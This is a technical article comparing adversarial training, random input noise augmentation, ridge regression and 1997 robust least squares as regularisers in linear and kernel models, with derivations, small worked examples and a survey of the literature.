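# Adversarial Training and Random Input Noise as Regularisers in Linear and Kernel Models

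## The two training rules and what it means for them to coincide

A model that fits its training data too closely tends to predict new data badly, because it has learned chance features of the sample along with the pattern. Regularisation methods try to prevent this. The standard method adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training error. Two others perturb the training inputs instead. Noise augmentation replaces each input with randomly perturbed copies that keep its label, and minimises the average loss over the copies. Adversarial training moves each input to the point within a set radius where the loss is largest, and minimises the average of these losses.

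The two rules arose from different concerns, but in linear models, and in the kernel models that extend them, both act much like a penalty on the size of the fitted function. Under some conditions they produce the same fitted function. How closely they agree depends on the model, the loss and the size of the perturbation. It also depends on how agreement is defined, since researchers have used "equivalent" to mean several different things.

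### An average and a maximum

Take n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and yᵢ is a real-valued label, and a model f that predicts y from x. With squared loss, noise augmentation minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ E[(yᵢ − f(xᵢ + ξ))²],

where E is the expectation over a random noise vector ξ. Adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δ))²,

where ‖·‖ is some measure of length and ε is the radius. Every training point gets its own δ and its own full radius. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, set the two objectives next to each other in almost exactly this form, and the only difference is the operation in the middle.

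The maximum in adversarial training is also an expectation, taken under a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst point. In effect, the adversary chooses the noise distribution after seeing the model. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this view, with a fixed distribution of perturbations giving random data augmentation and an optimised one giving larger gains in robustness. The expected loss under noise confined to the ball of radius ε therefore never exceeds the adversarial loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this point in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] in each coordinate. The inequality does not cover Gaussian noise, which can fall outside a ball of any radius.

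People add noise to improve predictions on ordinary new data. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives the usual intuition, that noise "smears out" each data point and makes it hard for a network to fit individual points precisely, and cites experiments from 1991 in which noise helped. The benefit is not guaranteed. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) lists noise injection among the techniques that earlier work found useful, but when it benchmarked nine other regularisers on ten datasets, their gains depended on the dataset and in many cases they did harm.

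Adversarial training is a defence against small, deliberately chosen changes to an image that make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Because a defence tuned to known attacks may fail against new ones, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a guarantee that if the worst loss over all allowed perturbations is small, no allowed perturbation fools the model. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly for neural networks, so they approximated it with repeated gradient steps. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their network kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, still count few effective defences apart from this kind of training, which takes far more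 computation than ordinary training and can bring unfavourable trade-offs.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise on MNIST. A neural network trained normally misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images, and adversarial training reduced that error to 17.9%. Training with noise of size ε gave essentially no protection. The error was 86.2% when ε was randomly added or subtracted at each pixel, and 90.4% with uniform noise in [−ε, ε]. Adversarial training also acted as an ordinary regulariser, lowering the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Anyone who says the two rules coincide has to explain why they differed so much in protection, and a good part of the explanation is scale.

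### Ridge regression with two coefficients

A linear model predicts f(x) = βᵀx, where β is a vector of d coefficients. The residual of a training point is yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ, the label minus the prediction at the unperturbed input. Least squares minimises the average squared residual, and ridge regression adds a penalty:

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + λ‖β‖₂²,

where ‖β‖₂ is the Euclidean length of β, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength.

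Suppose a linear model has two coefficients and a single training point, x = (1, 2) with label y = 5. Every β on the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fits the point exactly. Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation, and the shortest β that does so, the minimum-norm interpolator, is (1, 2). Ridge regression gives β = 5·(1, 2)/(5 + λ). At λ = 5 that is (0.5, 1), with a residual of 2.5. As λ falls towards zero the solution approaches (1, 2), and as λ grows it shrinks towards (0, 0). These solutions form the regularisation path, which here is a straight segment from the minimum-norm interpolator to the origin.

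Adversarial training depends on how far a perturbation can move a prediction. A perturbation δ changes βᵀx by βᵀδ. The largest value of βᵀδ over all δ of length at most 1 is the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖\*, which depends on the norm used to measure δ. If δ has Euclidean length at most 1, βᵀδ is largest when δ points along β, and the dual norm is also the Euclidean norm. For β = (1, 2), this is √5, or about 2.24. If instead each coordinate may move by up to 1 independently (the ℓ∞ norm), βᵀδ is largest when every coordinate moves by 1 in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The dual norm is then the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), which is 1 + 2 = 3 for the same β.

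In a linear model, the adversary adds ε‖β‖\* to the absolute residual before squaring, whereas zero-mean noise of variance σ² per coordinate adds σ²‖β‖₂² to the squared residual on average. Noise augmentation on the single point is therefore ridge regression with λ = σ², and its solution moves gradually from the exact fit towards zero as σ² grows. With a Euclidean adversary, the solution instead switches abruptly from the exact fit to zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-point dataset to show why, and the same argument applies here. The best β lies along x, so it can be written as t·(1, 2), and adversarial training minimises |5 − 5t| + √5·εt. This is linear in t between 0 and 1, so the minimum is at t = 1, the exact fit, when ε is below √5, and at t = 0 when ε is above √5. At ε = √5, every t between 0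 and 1 is a solution.

With more data, the contrast is much smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues used a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each to plot how the coefficients change with the penalty in ridge regression and with the radius in Euclidean adversarial training. The curves look very similar, except that the adversarial coefficients are exactly zero at a large enough radius, while ridge coefficients only approach zero.

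### Kernels and the feature map

Kernel methods keep the algebra of linear regression and let the fitted function bend. A feature map φ turns each input x into a longer vector φ(x), possibly an infinitely long one, and the model is linear in those features:

f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and the f inside them plays the part that β plays in a linear model. The kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ gives the inner product of two feature vectors directly, so nobody has to write the features out. The functions built in this way form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, in which evaluating a function at a point means taking an inner product with that point's feature vector. Each positive definite kernel has exactly one such space, a theorem of Aronszajn's that the review *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) sets out. Kernel ridge regression is ridge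 regression with the squared RKHS norm ‖f‖² as the penalty:

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

Its solution always has the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of similarities to the n training points, so training only requires finding the n weights αᵢ.

With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, the feature map is φ(x) = x and the function f is β, so this reduces to the previous case. The Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²) equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate set by γ. Its feature vectors have length 1 and infinitely many entries.

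A kernel model is linear in f but generally not in x, which changes the effect of perturbing x. Under the linear kernel, moving x by δ moves the feature vector by exactly δ. Under the Gaussian kernel, the same δ moves the feature vector in a direction that depends on x, by a distance of √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²)), which is always less than √2. Finding the worst δ then no longer has a simple solution. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as generally intractable and proposes perturbing φ(x) directly, which is a different problem from perturbing x. Yadav and colleagues still perturb the input, but train on an approximation.

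Zhang and Li study kernel models because very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent behave approximately like kernel regression with a particular kernel, so theorems about kernel models give at least a hint of how neural networks behave.

### Four things "coincide" can mean

Two training rules coincide in the strongest sense when they have the same objective, meaning that for every candidate f, the two quantities being minimised are equal, perhaps up to a constant. The rules then agree on every dataset, whatever further penalty is added to both and whatever optimisation method is used. Noise augmentation of a linear model and ridge regression coincide in this sense.

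The two training rules can have the same solution when the noise variance is matched to the radius, even if their objectives differ almost everywhere. If ridge regression with penalty λ has the same solution as adversarial training at a given radius, λ is the effective ridge strength of that radius. Such a λ may not exist. In the one-point example, adversarial training at radius 1 gives the exact fit (1, 2), which ridge regression does not give for any positive λ. When a matching λ does exist, it generally depends on the data, including the labels, so it cannot be determined in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar correspondence between ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty), and note that the map between radius and penalty has no closed formula.

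The two rules can have the same path, meaning that they produce the same full set of solutions as their strengths vary, even if they reach a given solution at different strengths. This is often enough in practice, because an analyst who scans the whole path and keeps the model with the lowest error on held-out data will end up with the same model either way. In the one-point example, however, the two paths are equal as sets only if one counts the ties at the single radius √5. An analyst who tried radii of 1, 2 and 3 would find only the two endpoints.

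Finally, the two rules can have the same limit as the perturbations shrink. This is trivial when least squares has a unique solution, because any rule whose perturbations vanish then approaches that solution. A shared limit is more informative when many functions fit the data exactly and the form of the vanishing perturbation determines which one is selected. In the one-point example, both rules select (1, 2) in the limit, even though their solutions at any moderate strength are very different. Bishop's equivalence between noise and a penalty is a small-noise result, and so is Zhang and Li's comparison of noise with an adversary, in which the ridge penalty also shrinks. A shared limit alone does not guarantee that the rules agree at the perturbation sizes people use in training.

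### How large is noise that matches an adversary?

The natural common scale for all of these comparisons is the noise's second moments rather than its length. With squared loss and a model linear in its features, the noise matters only through its first and second moments. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) extends this to the test error for a very general class of augmentations, using the moments of the perturbed features. For zero-mean noise on the inputs of a linear model, only the second-moment matrix S = E[ξξᵀ] matters. This is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries are the mean squares of the noise coordinates.

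Let ξ have fixed length ε and a uniformly random direction. Since all directions are equally likely, S must be a multiple of the identity matrix I. Its diagonal entries must add up to the squared length ε², so S = (ε²/d)I. Conversely, noise with S = ε²I has a mean squared length of dε², so its typical length is ε√d.

Noise with S = ε²I matches a Euclidean adversary of radius ε because it changes a linear prediction by ε‖β‖₂ in root mean square, which is the most the adversary can change it. For an MNIST image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, this noise is √784 = 28 times as long as the adversary's perturbation. Noise of the same length as that perturbation would typically change the prediction by 1/28 as much, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to β.

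The same factor appears in the amount of noise needed to change a classifier's answer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the decision boundaries are flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that causes an error. If the adversary can search within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of d.

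By this measure, the noise in the MNIST control experiment was much weaker than the adversary. The adversary could shift every pixel by ε = 0.25, which moves a linear prediction by 0.25‖β‖₁. Random shifts of ±0.25 have the same total length but typically move the prediction by only 0.25‖β‖₂, which is 28 times less if the coefficients are all of similar size. To move it as much as the adversary does, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7 per pixel, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. The networks in the experiment were not linear, so this is only a partial explanation, but it makes the failure of the noise unsurprising. Zhang and Li's simulations have a related problem. Their limit formula for the adversary has the identity matrix where the formula for noise has the second moment, but they simulate noise with random vectors of length ε, whose second moment is smaller by a factor of d.

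The extra length of the noise is harmless in a linear model, since the prediction changes in proportion to the perturbation, however large. Length matters more with a Gaussian kernel, such as the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/768) that Zhang and Li use on MNIST. An adversary of radius 1 leaves the kernel value between the original and the perturbed image at 0.999 or higher. Noise with the matching second moment has a typical length of 28 and lowers the value to about 0.36.

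## Random input noise as a ridge penalty: the results of the 1990s

### The exact result for linear models

The penalty takes a few lines to derive. Let r = y − βᵀx be the residual of one training pair. Adding noise ξ to x changes the error from r to r − βᵀξ, so the squared error becomes

(r − βᵀξ)² = r² − 2r(βᵀξ) + (βᵀξ)².

Now average over the noise. The first term contains no noise. The second averages to zero, because ξ has zero mean and is independent of the data. The third equals βᵀξξᵀβ, and its average is βᵀSβ by the definition of S. Over the whole training set, noise augmentation therefore minimises

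(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + βᵀSβ.

The derivation does not require the noise to be small. Setting S = σ²I gives ridge regression with λ = σ². Some papers minimise the sum of squared residuals instead of the average, which makes their λ n times larger. For example, *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) gives λ = nσ².

Random-noise training and adversarial training differ in the middle term of the expanded squared error. This term averages to zero under random noise, but an adversary makes it as large as possible, which is 2ε times the absolute residual times the dual norm of β.

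The shape of the noise distribution doesn't matter, because the averaged loss depends on the noise only through S. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, uniform noise on [−√3σ, √3σ] and a coin flip between +σ and −σ all have S = σ²I, so they give the same objective and the same β on every dataset. So does noise that is zero 99% of the time and ±10σ otherwise. This holds because the squared loss of a linear model is quadratic in x. In kernel models higher moments matter too, and classification losses change the penalty in other ways.

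Input noise does not affect any intercept in the model, so the penalty excludes it, as Bishop (1995) points out in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*. Standard weight decay (the neural-network name for a ridge penalty) often includes the intercept.

The noise can also depend on the inputs, provided its mean is zero at every training point. The penalty then uses the average of the noise's second-moment matrices at those points. Morisset and colleagues give the general decomposition for a model linear in its features. The expected loss is the squared error of the averaged features against the averaged labels, plus a quadratic penalty from the covariance of the perturbed features, plus a linear term if the perturbations of features and labels are correlated. One of their examples is random masking. If the masking sets each coordinate of x to zero with probability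 ½ and doubles it otherwise, the mean stays at x and the penalty is Σⱼ mⱼβⱼ², where mⱼ is the mean square of coordinate j in the training data. Unlike ordinary ridge regression, this penalty gives the same predictions whether a length is in metres or centimetres.

### Correlated noise with two coefficients

Correlation between the noise coordinates changes the estimator even when the amount of noise stays the same. Take the single training point x = (1, 2) with label 5 again, and give each coordinate noise of variance 1 with correlation ρ between them. The penalty is

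βᵀSβ = β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂,

and for one training point the minimiser is β = 5·S⁻¹x/(1 + xᵀS⁻¹x).

| Correlation ρ | Solution β | Residual | Limit of β as the noise shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.83 | (1, 2) |
| 0.5 | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 2.5) |
| −0.5 | (1.29, 1.61) | 0.48 | (1.43, 1.79) |

The mean squared length of the noise is 2 in every row. With ρ = 0.5, the errors in the two coordinates tend to have the same sign, so they add up when the two coefficients have the same sign. This makes the penalty three times as heavy along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), which is enough here to reduce the first coefficient to zero. With ρ = −0.5, the errors tend to cancel along (1, 1), so the penalty there is lighter and the model can fit the point more closely.

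The last column gives the limit as S is multiplied by a factor that goes to zero. All three limits fit the label exactly, but they differ because each minimises βᵀSβ for its own S among the β that fit. Only isotropic noise selects the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Bishop's argument for nonlinear models

For a smooth nonlinear model f, the calculation needs an approximation. Bishop assumed small noise and expanded the prediction to second order:

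f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξᵀ∇f + ½ξᵀHξ,

where the gradient ∇f collects the first derivatives of f with respect to the inputs and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract this from y, square, and drop everything beyond second order in ξ. With r = y − f(x), what remains is

r² − 2r(ξᵀ∇f) + (ξᵀ∇f)² − r(ξᵀHξ).

For noise with S = σ²I, the average is

r² + σ²‖∇f‖² − σ²r·Δf,

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xⱼ². The first penalty discourages steep functions. In a linear model the gradient is β everywhere and the second derivatives are zero, which gives back σ²‖β‖₂².

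The last term is awkward because second derivatives take a lot of computation during training and the term has no lower bound. Wherever the residual is positive, a flexible model can make the term arbitrarily negative by bending upwards more sharply at that point. The true expected loss cannot be negative, so in that case the truncated expansion no longer approximates it well.

Bishop's main result is an argument for dropping this term. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary least squares returns the average label at each input, E[y | x]. Small noise moves that solution by an amount of order σ², so the average residual at each x is also of order σ², although individual residuals can be large. The term multiplies this average by another σ², which makes it of order σ⁴, and Bishop discards it. The remaining penalty, σ² times the mean squared gradient, belongs to a family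 that Tikhonov had studied, hence the paper's title. Bishop claimed only that the same function minimises both objectives, not that the objectives are equal.

(The journal version prints the second-derivative term with an extra factor of ½. Bishop's technical report from the same year has the correct weight.)

The last step is incomplete because it shows only that the discarded term is small at the minimum. The term can still move the minimum if its slope there is not small, and its slope is of order σ², like that of the gradient penalty. Suppose, for example, that the inputs fill a long interval evenly, every label is exactly x², and f may be any smooth function. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain that a flexible model trained on noisy inputs learns the target function averaged over the noise. Away from the ends of the interval, that average is x² + σ². Minimising the squared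 error plus σ² times the squared gradient gives x² + 2σ² instead, and putting the second-derivative term back restores x² + σ². Bishop's penalty thus gives a correction of the right direction and order, but in this case twice the right size. Calling the penalty "equivalent" to training with noise is therefore too strong for nonlinear models, even when the noise is small.

Edwards and Murray (1996), in *Modelling weight- and input-noise in MLP learning*, doubted that real problems often meet Bishop's ideal conditions. In their simulations, the second-derivative term could influence the trained network, but the first-derivative term dominated.

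Another problem is that finite datasets usually contain only one label per input, so there is nothing to average. Two recent papers that reuse the argument replace the averaging with stronger assumptions. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, assume that the model fits the training labels almost exactly. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, require either a nearly correct prediction at the training point or a model that is close to linear in the directions of the noise. A nearly correct prediction is an odd requirement for a regulariser, which people add to stop the model from fitting every label. A linear model meets the second condition automatically.

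With a finite dataset and a flexible enough model, the solution can also be found exactly, without an expansion. Reed and Marks derive it from the fact that the best prediction under squared loss is the expected label given the noisy input. At a point z, this is a weighted average of the training labels, with each label's weight proportional to the noise density at z − xᵢ. Because the solution depends on the whole density, Gaussian and coin-flip noise with the same S would produce quite different functions, whereas in a linear model they produce the same one.

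### Earlier derivations, and noise on the labels

Bishop corrected and simplified earlier work. Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*, had studied how to fit noiseless data so that predictions stay accurate when later inputs are noisy, and Bishop credits that work with the full penalty, including second derivatives. Matsuoka had argued in 1992 that training with noisy inputs is equivalent to reducing a network's sensitivity, but Bishop found that Matsuoka's expansion treated the second-order terms inconsistently. Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, likewise attributed Matsuoka's conclusions to a calculation error and published a corrected version.

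Bishop's technical report also criticises *Similarities of error regularization, sigmoid gain scaling, target smoothing, and training with jitter* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1995) for discarding the second derivatives arbitrarily. Expanding f only to first order and then squaring gives the gradient penalty directly, and Reed and Marks still present it that way in their textbook. But the squared first-order term (ξᵀ∇f)² is of the same order as r(ξᵀHξ), so a consistent expansion has to keep both terms unless there is a reason to drop one. The textbook refers readers to Bishop for the stronger result and traces the linear case to earlier work on single-layer networks, where input noise had already produced weight decay.

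Label noise has much less effect than input noise. If ζ is zero-mean noise added to y, independent of everything else, the expected squared error is r² plus the variance of ζ. That variance does not depend on the model, so the noise does not change the minimiser. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, showed for neural networks that weak output noise only adds a constant to the objective. In An's simulations, output noise had practically no effect on generalisation. Weight noise helped in the classification problem An tried but not in the regression problem. Label noise does matter when it is correlated with the input noise, because of the linear term in Morisset and colleagues' decomposition.

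### Choosing the directions to penalise

For noise with a general covariance S, the gradient penalty in Bishop's expansion becomes ∇fᵀS∇f. The noise makes the model less sensitive only in directions where it has variance, so choosing the covariance also chooses the penalty. In *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training*, Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000) identified both the direction and the amount of noise as factors that determine whether it helps a classifier.

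Jacobsen and colleagues observe that high-dimensional data often lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Isotropic noise then pushes most points off the surface, to places where no real data occur. Their simplest remedy is to project the noise onto the plane tangent to the surface at each training point. If P is the projection matrix, then S = σ²P, and the penalty applies only to the part of the gradient along the surface. They also tried noise that follows the curve of the surface.

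They tested this with small neural networks trained on points from six surfaces in three dimensions. The only clear improvement was on the Swiss roll, a tightly curved sheet whose neighbouring layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet. As a multiple of the error without noise, the test error there was 1.00 with isotropic noise, 0.62 with tangent noise, and 0.47 and 0.46 with the two kinds of noise that follow the surface. On the other five surfaces, no kind of noise changed the error by more than its standard error, even with the best noise level chosen for each.

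If the inputs to a linear model all lie in a subspace, tangent noise stays in that subspace too, so neither the data nor the penalty restricts the part of β perpendicular to it. Isotropic noise would set that part to zero.

Ballyk and colleagues shaped S for a different reason. They wanted to decode imagined digits from magnetic recordings of brain activity, in which eye movements and heartbeats produce large disturbances. They separated these disturbances from the recordings, rescaled them and mixed them back in at random, rather than only removing them. If Σ is the covariance of the injected disturbance, the penalty under squared loss is the sum of ∇fᵀΣ∇f over the decoder's outputs. This penalty is largest for decoders that react to eye movements and heartbeats.

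There is only weak evidence that noise of this shape works better than white noise. On recordings averaged over ten trials, a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.3% with the shaped noise and to 74.7% with white noise, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points. A simpler network's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.4% with the shaped noise and to 57.8% with white noise. Without averaging over trials, the shaped noise made almost no difference to either network. All the data came from one person.

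### A finite number of noisy copies

The ridge equivalence concerns an expectation, and a computer that trains on noisy data draws only finitely many samples. Suppose someone makes K noisy copies of each training point before training and keeps them fixed. The average loss over the copies is

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² − (2/nK) Σᵢₖ rᵢ(βᵀξᵢₖ) + βᵀŜβ,

where ξᵢₖ is the noise in copy k of point i and Ŝ is the average of ξᵢₖξᵢₖᵀ over all copies. Two things have changed from the exact result. Ŝ is only an estimate of S, and the middle term no longer vanishes, because the noise that was actually drawn rarely averages to exactly zero.

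With few copies, the middle term can move the solution far from the ridge solution. For x = (1, 2) and y = 5 again, the noise vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5) give the copies (1.5, 2) and (1, 1.5), both with label 5. Ŝ is exactly 0.125·I for these two vectors, so the ridge formula predicts β = (0.98, 1.95). Least squares on the two copies instead gives β = (−10, 10), which fits both copies perfectly but predicts 10 at the original point. The noise has made the coefficients several times larger, when it should have shrunk them. Adding the mirror-image copies, with noise (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), cancels the middle term and gives exactly the ridge solution.

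The perfect fit in this example follows from the number of equations. The nK noisy copies give nK equations in d unknown coefficients. If nK is at most d and the noise has a continuous distribution with variance in every direction, the noisy inputs are almost surely linearly independent, so some β satisfies all the equations. With 100 training points in 1,000 dimensions, a linear model can fit ten noisy copies of every point exactly. The training loss is then zero, so the copies change what the model interpolates but do not prevent interpolation.

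Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, found the same threshold in a model that is linear in randomly generated features. Without noise, the training error reaches zero and the test error peaks when there are as many features as training points. With K noisy copies of each point, both happen at K times that number of features. As K grows, the noisy problem approaches one with a weighted ridge penalty, and in one of their simulations 180 copies per point came close to that limit. Their formulas depend on a conjecture about Gaussian approximations, which they checked by simulation.

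Drawing new noise at every training step avoids most of these problems. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) analyses gradient descent for linear regression on the original data together with K noisy copies. If the copies are new at each step, their noise is independent of the current coefficients, and the expected update is that of ridge regression with λ = σ²K/(K + 1). The factor K/(K + 1) appears because the original points carry no noise. One copy gives half the full penalty and nine copies give 90% of it, so further copies add little regularisation. They can still make training look faster, because when the loss is a sum over all copies, K copies act like a learning rate K + 1 times as large.

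If the copies are fixed, the coefficients depend on the particular noise in them, and this calculation no longer holds. In Hagiwara's experiments, fixed and fresh copies had very similar effects when the model had fewer coefficients than data points. With more coefficients, their effects differed because the model overfitted the fixed noise.

Averaging over noise was also slow on the computers of the time. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, studied a small network whose average output under Gaussian noise they could compute exactly, by rescaling its hidden units. The formula took a few seconds on a personal computer. Averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid took about 20 hours and gave nearly the same answer. Cost was one of the reasons Bishop recommended minimising the penalised error directly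 instead of training on noisy copies. In a linear model the direct route is especially short. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y is the vector of labels, the solution for infinitely many noisy copies is

β = (XᵀX/n + S)⁻¹Xᵀy/n,

and computing it takes no random numbers.

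## Worst-case error with a shared perturbation budget: robust least squares from 1997

In 1997 two groups, working independently, replaced random errors in the inputs with the worst errors of a limited size. They wanted coefficients that would still fit reasonably well if the data contained small measurement errors. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the largest residual norm that bounded errors could cause. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, solved a nearly identical problem. Total least squares, an older method, also allows for errors in the inputs, but it corrects the data to improve the fit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that it can make large corrections to data that are almost exact.

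### The worst perturbation of a whole dataset

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and let r = y − Xβ be the vector of residuals. The adversary replaces X with X + Δ, where the Frobenius norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most ρ. This shared budget limits the total perturbation of the dataset, and the adversary may use all of it on one sample. Adversarial training instead has a per-sample budget, which limits the perturbation of each input separately.

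The perturbed residual vector is r − Δβ. By the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δβ‖₂, and ‖Δβ‖₂ is at most ρ‖β‖₂. The adversary reaches both limits at once by choosing

Δ = −ρ · rβᵀ / (‖r‖₂‖β‖₂),

because −Δβ then points along r and has length ρ‖β‖₂. The worst-case residual norm is therefore

‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂.

This Δ moves each input parallel to β by a distance proportional to the size of its residual, so a perfectly fitted point does not move.

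Suppose a model has one coefficient, β, and two training points, both with input 1, and with labels 3 and 1. At β = 1 the residuals are 2 and 0. An adversary with ρ = 1 uses the whole budget to move the first point's input from 1 to 0, which raises its residual from 2 to 3. The formula also gives 2 + 1·1 = 3.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues limited the largest singular value of Δ instead of its Frobenius norm. This gives the same answer because the worst Δ has rank one, and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, list a family of limits on the singular values that lead to the same formula.

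### Why the solutions are ridge solutions

Suppose β minimises the worst-case norm, and neither r nor β is zero. The objective is then differentiable at β, and setting its gradient to zero gives

Xᵀr/‖r‖₂ = ρβ/‖β‖₂, or Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = (ρ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂) β.

The same condition for ridge regression is Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = nλβ. So β is a ridge solution, and also the solution of noise augmentation with variance

σ² = λ = ρ‖r‖₂ / (n‖β‖₂).

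The argument also holds in reverse because both objectives are convex, so any β that satisfies the condition is a minimiser. Unless Xᵀy is zero, every ridge solution with λ > 0 has a nonzero β and a nonzero r, and it solves the robust problem at ρ = nλ‖β‖₂/‖r‖₂. The two rules therefore have the same solution path, apart from its endpoints. For the two-point dataset, the matching strengths are as follows.

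| Shared budget ρ | Solution β | Residual norm | Matching noise variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.63 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.18 | 0.5 | 2.55 | 3 |
| 1.265 or more | 0 | 3.16 | none (infinite) |

It may seem odd that the paths agree when the objectives do not. Write s = ‖r‖₂/√n for the root-mean-square residual and ε = ρ/√n for the root-mean-square distance that the adversary may move an input. Squaring the worst-case norm and dividing by n gives

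s² + 2εs‖β‖₂ + ε²‖β‖₂²,

whereas noise augmentation minimises s² + σ²‖β‖₂². The cross term in the middle has no counterpart under noise. But both objectives depend on β only through s and ‖β‖₂, and both increase in each. A minimiser of either one must therefore have the smallest possible residual norm for its length, and the ridge solutions are exactly the vectors with that property. The cross term only changes which of them the adversary's problem selects.

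In these units the matching variance is σ² = εs/‖β‖₂. Noise with variance ε² changes a prediction by as much as the adversary does, but ε² equals the matching variance only if s = ε‖β‖₂. When the residuals are larger than the adversary's effect on the predictions, reproducing the robust solution takes a variance greater than ε². In the third row of the table, ε² is 0.5 but the matching variance is 1.

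The matching λ depends on r and β, which themselves depend on λ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce this to one equation in one unknown, which can be solved by bisection after a singular value decomposition of X. They call the result "automatic regularization" because the user states how wrong the data might be and the data then determine λ. El Ghaoui and Lebret also say their method gives a rigorous way to compute the regularisation parameter. This helps only if the user knows the size of the errors, since otherwise choosing ρ is no easier than choosing λ.

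### Exact fits, zero solutions and uncertain labels

The gradient argument leaves out the two cases where the objective has a kink. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that the zero vector is a solution when ρ is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂. If some β fits every label exactly, the minimum-norm interpolator β̄ is also a solution for every ρ up to a lower threshold, which is ‖β̄‖₂/‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖₂ when XXᵀ is invertible. Noise augmentation approaches the interpolator as σ² goes to zero and the zero vector as σ² goes to infinity, but never reaches either.

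Between the thresholds, each ρ corresponds to one positive λ. In the one-point example x = (1, 2), y = 5, both thresholds equal √5, so the solution jumps from the exact fit to zero at ρ = √5. (With one sample, a shared budget and a per-sample budget are the same.) With more samples, the thresholds are equal only if y is an eigenvector of XXᵀ, which is rare.

If the labels may be wrong too, the result depends on whether they have their own budget. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave them one, which adds a constant to the worst-case norm and leaves the solution unchanged. Independent label noise drops out of noise augmentation in much the same way. El Ghaoui and Lebret put inputs and labels under one budget. As the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents their result, the objective becomes

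‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ√(‖β‖₂² + 1).

The extra 1 appears because the label acts like one more input, with its coefficient fixed at −1. The solutions are still ridge solutions, now with λ = ρ‖r‖₂/(n√(‖β‖₂² + 1)). However, the penalty has no kink at zero, so the coefficients no longer vanish at a finite ρ. In the two-point example with ρ = 1, the solution is about 1.32 instead of 1. The coefficient shrinks less even though the adversary has more options, because part of the budget now goes to the labels, and shrinking the coefficient doesn't protect against changes to the labels.

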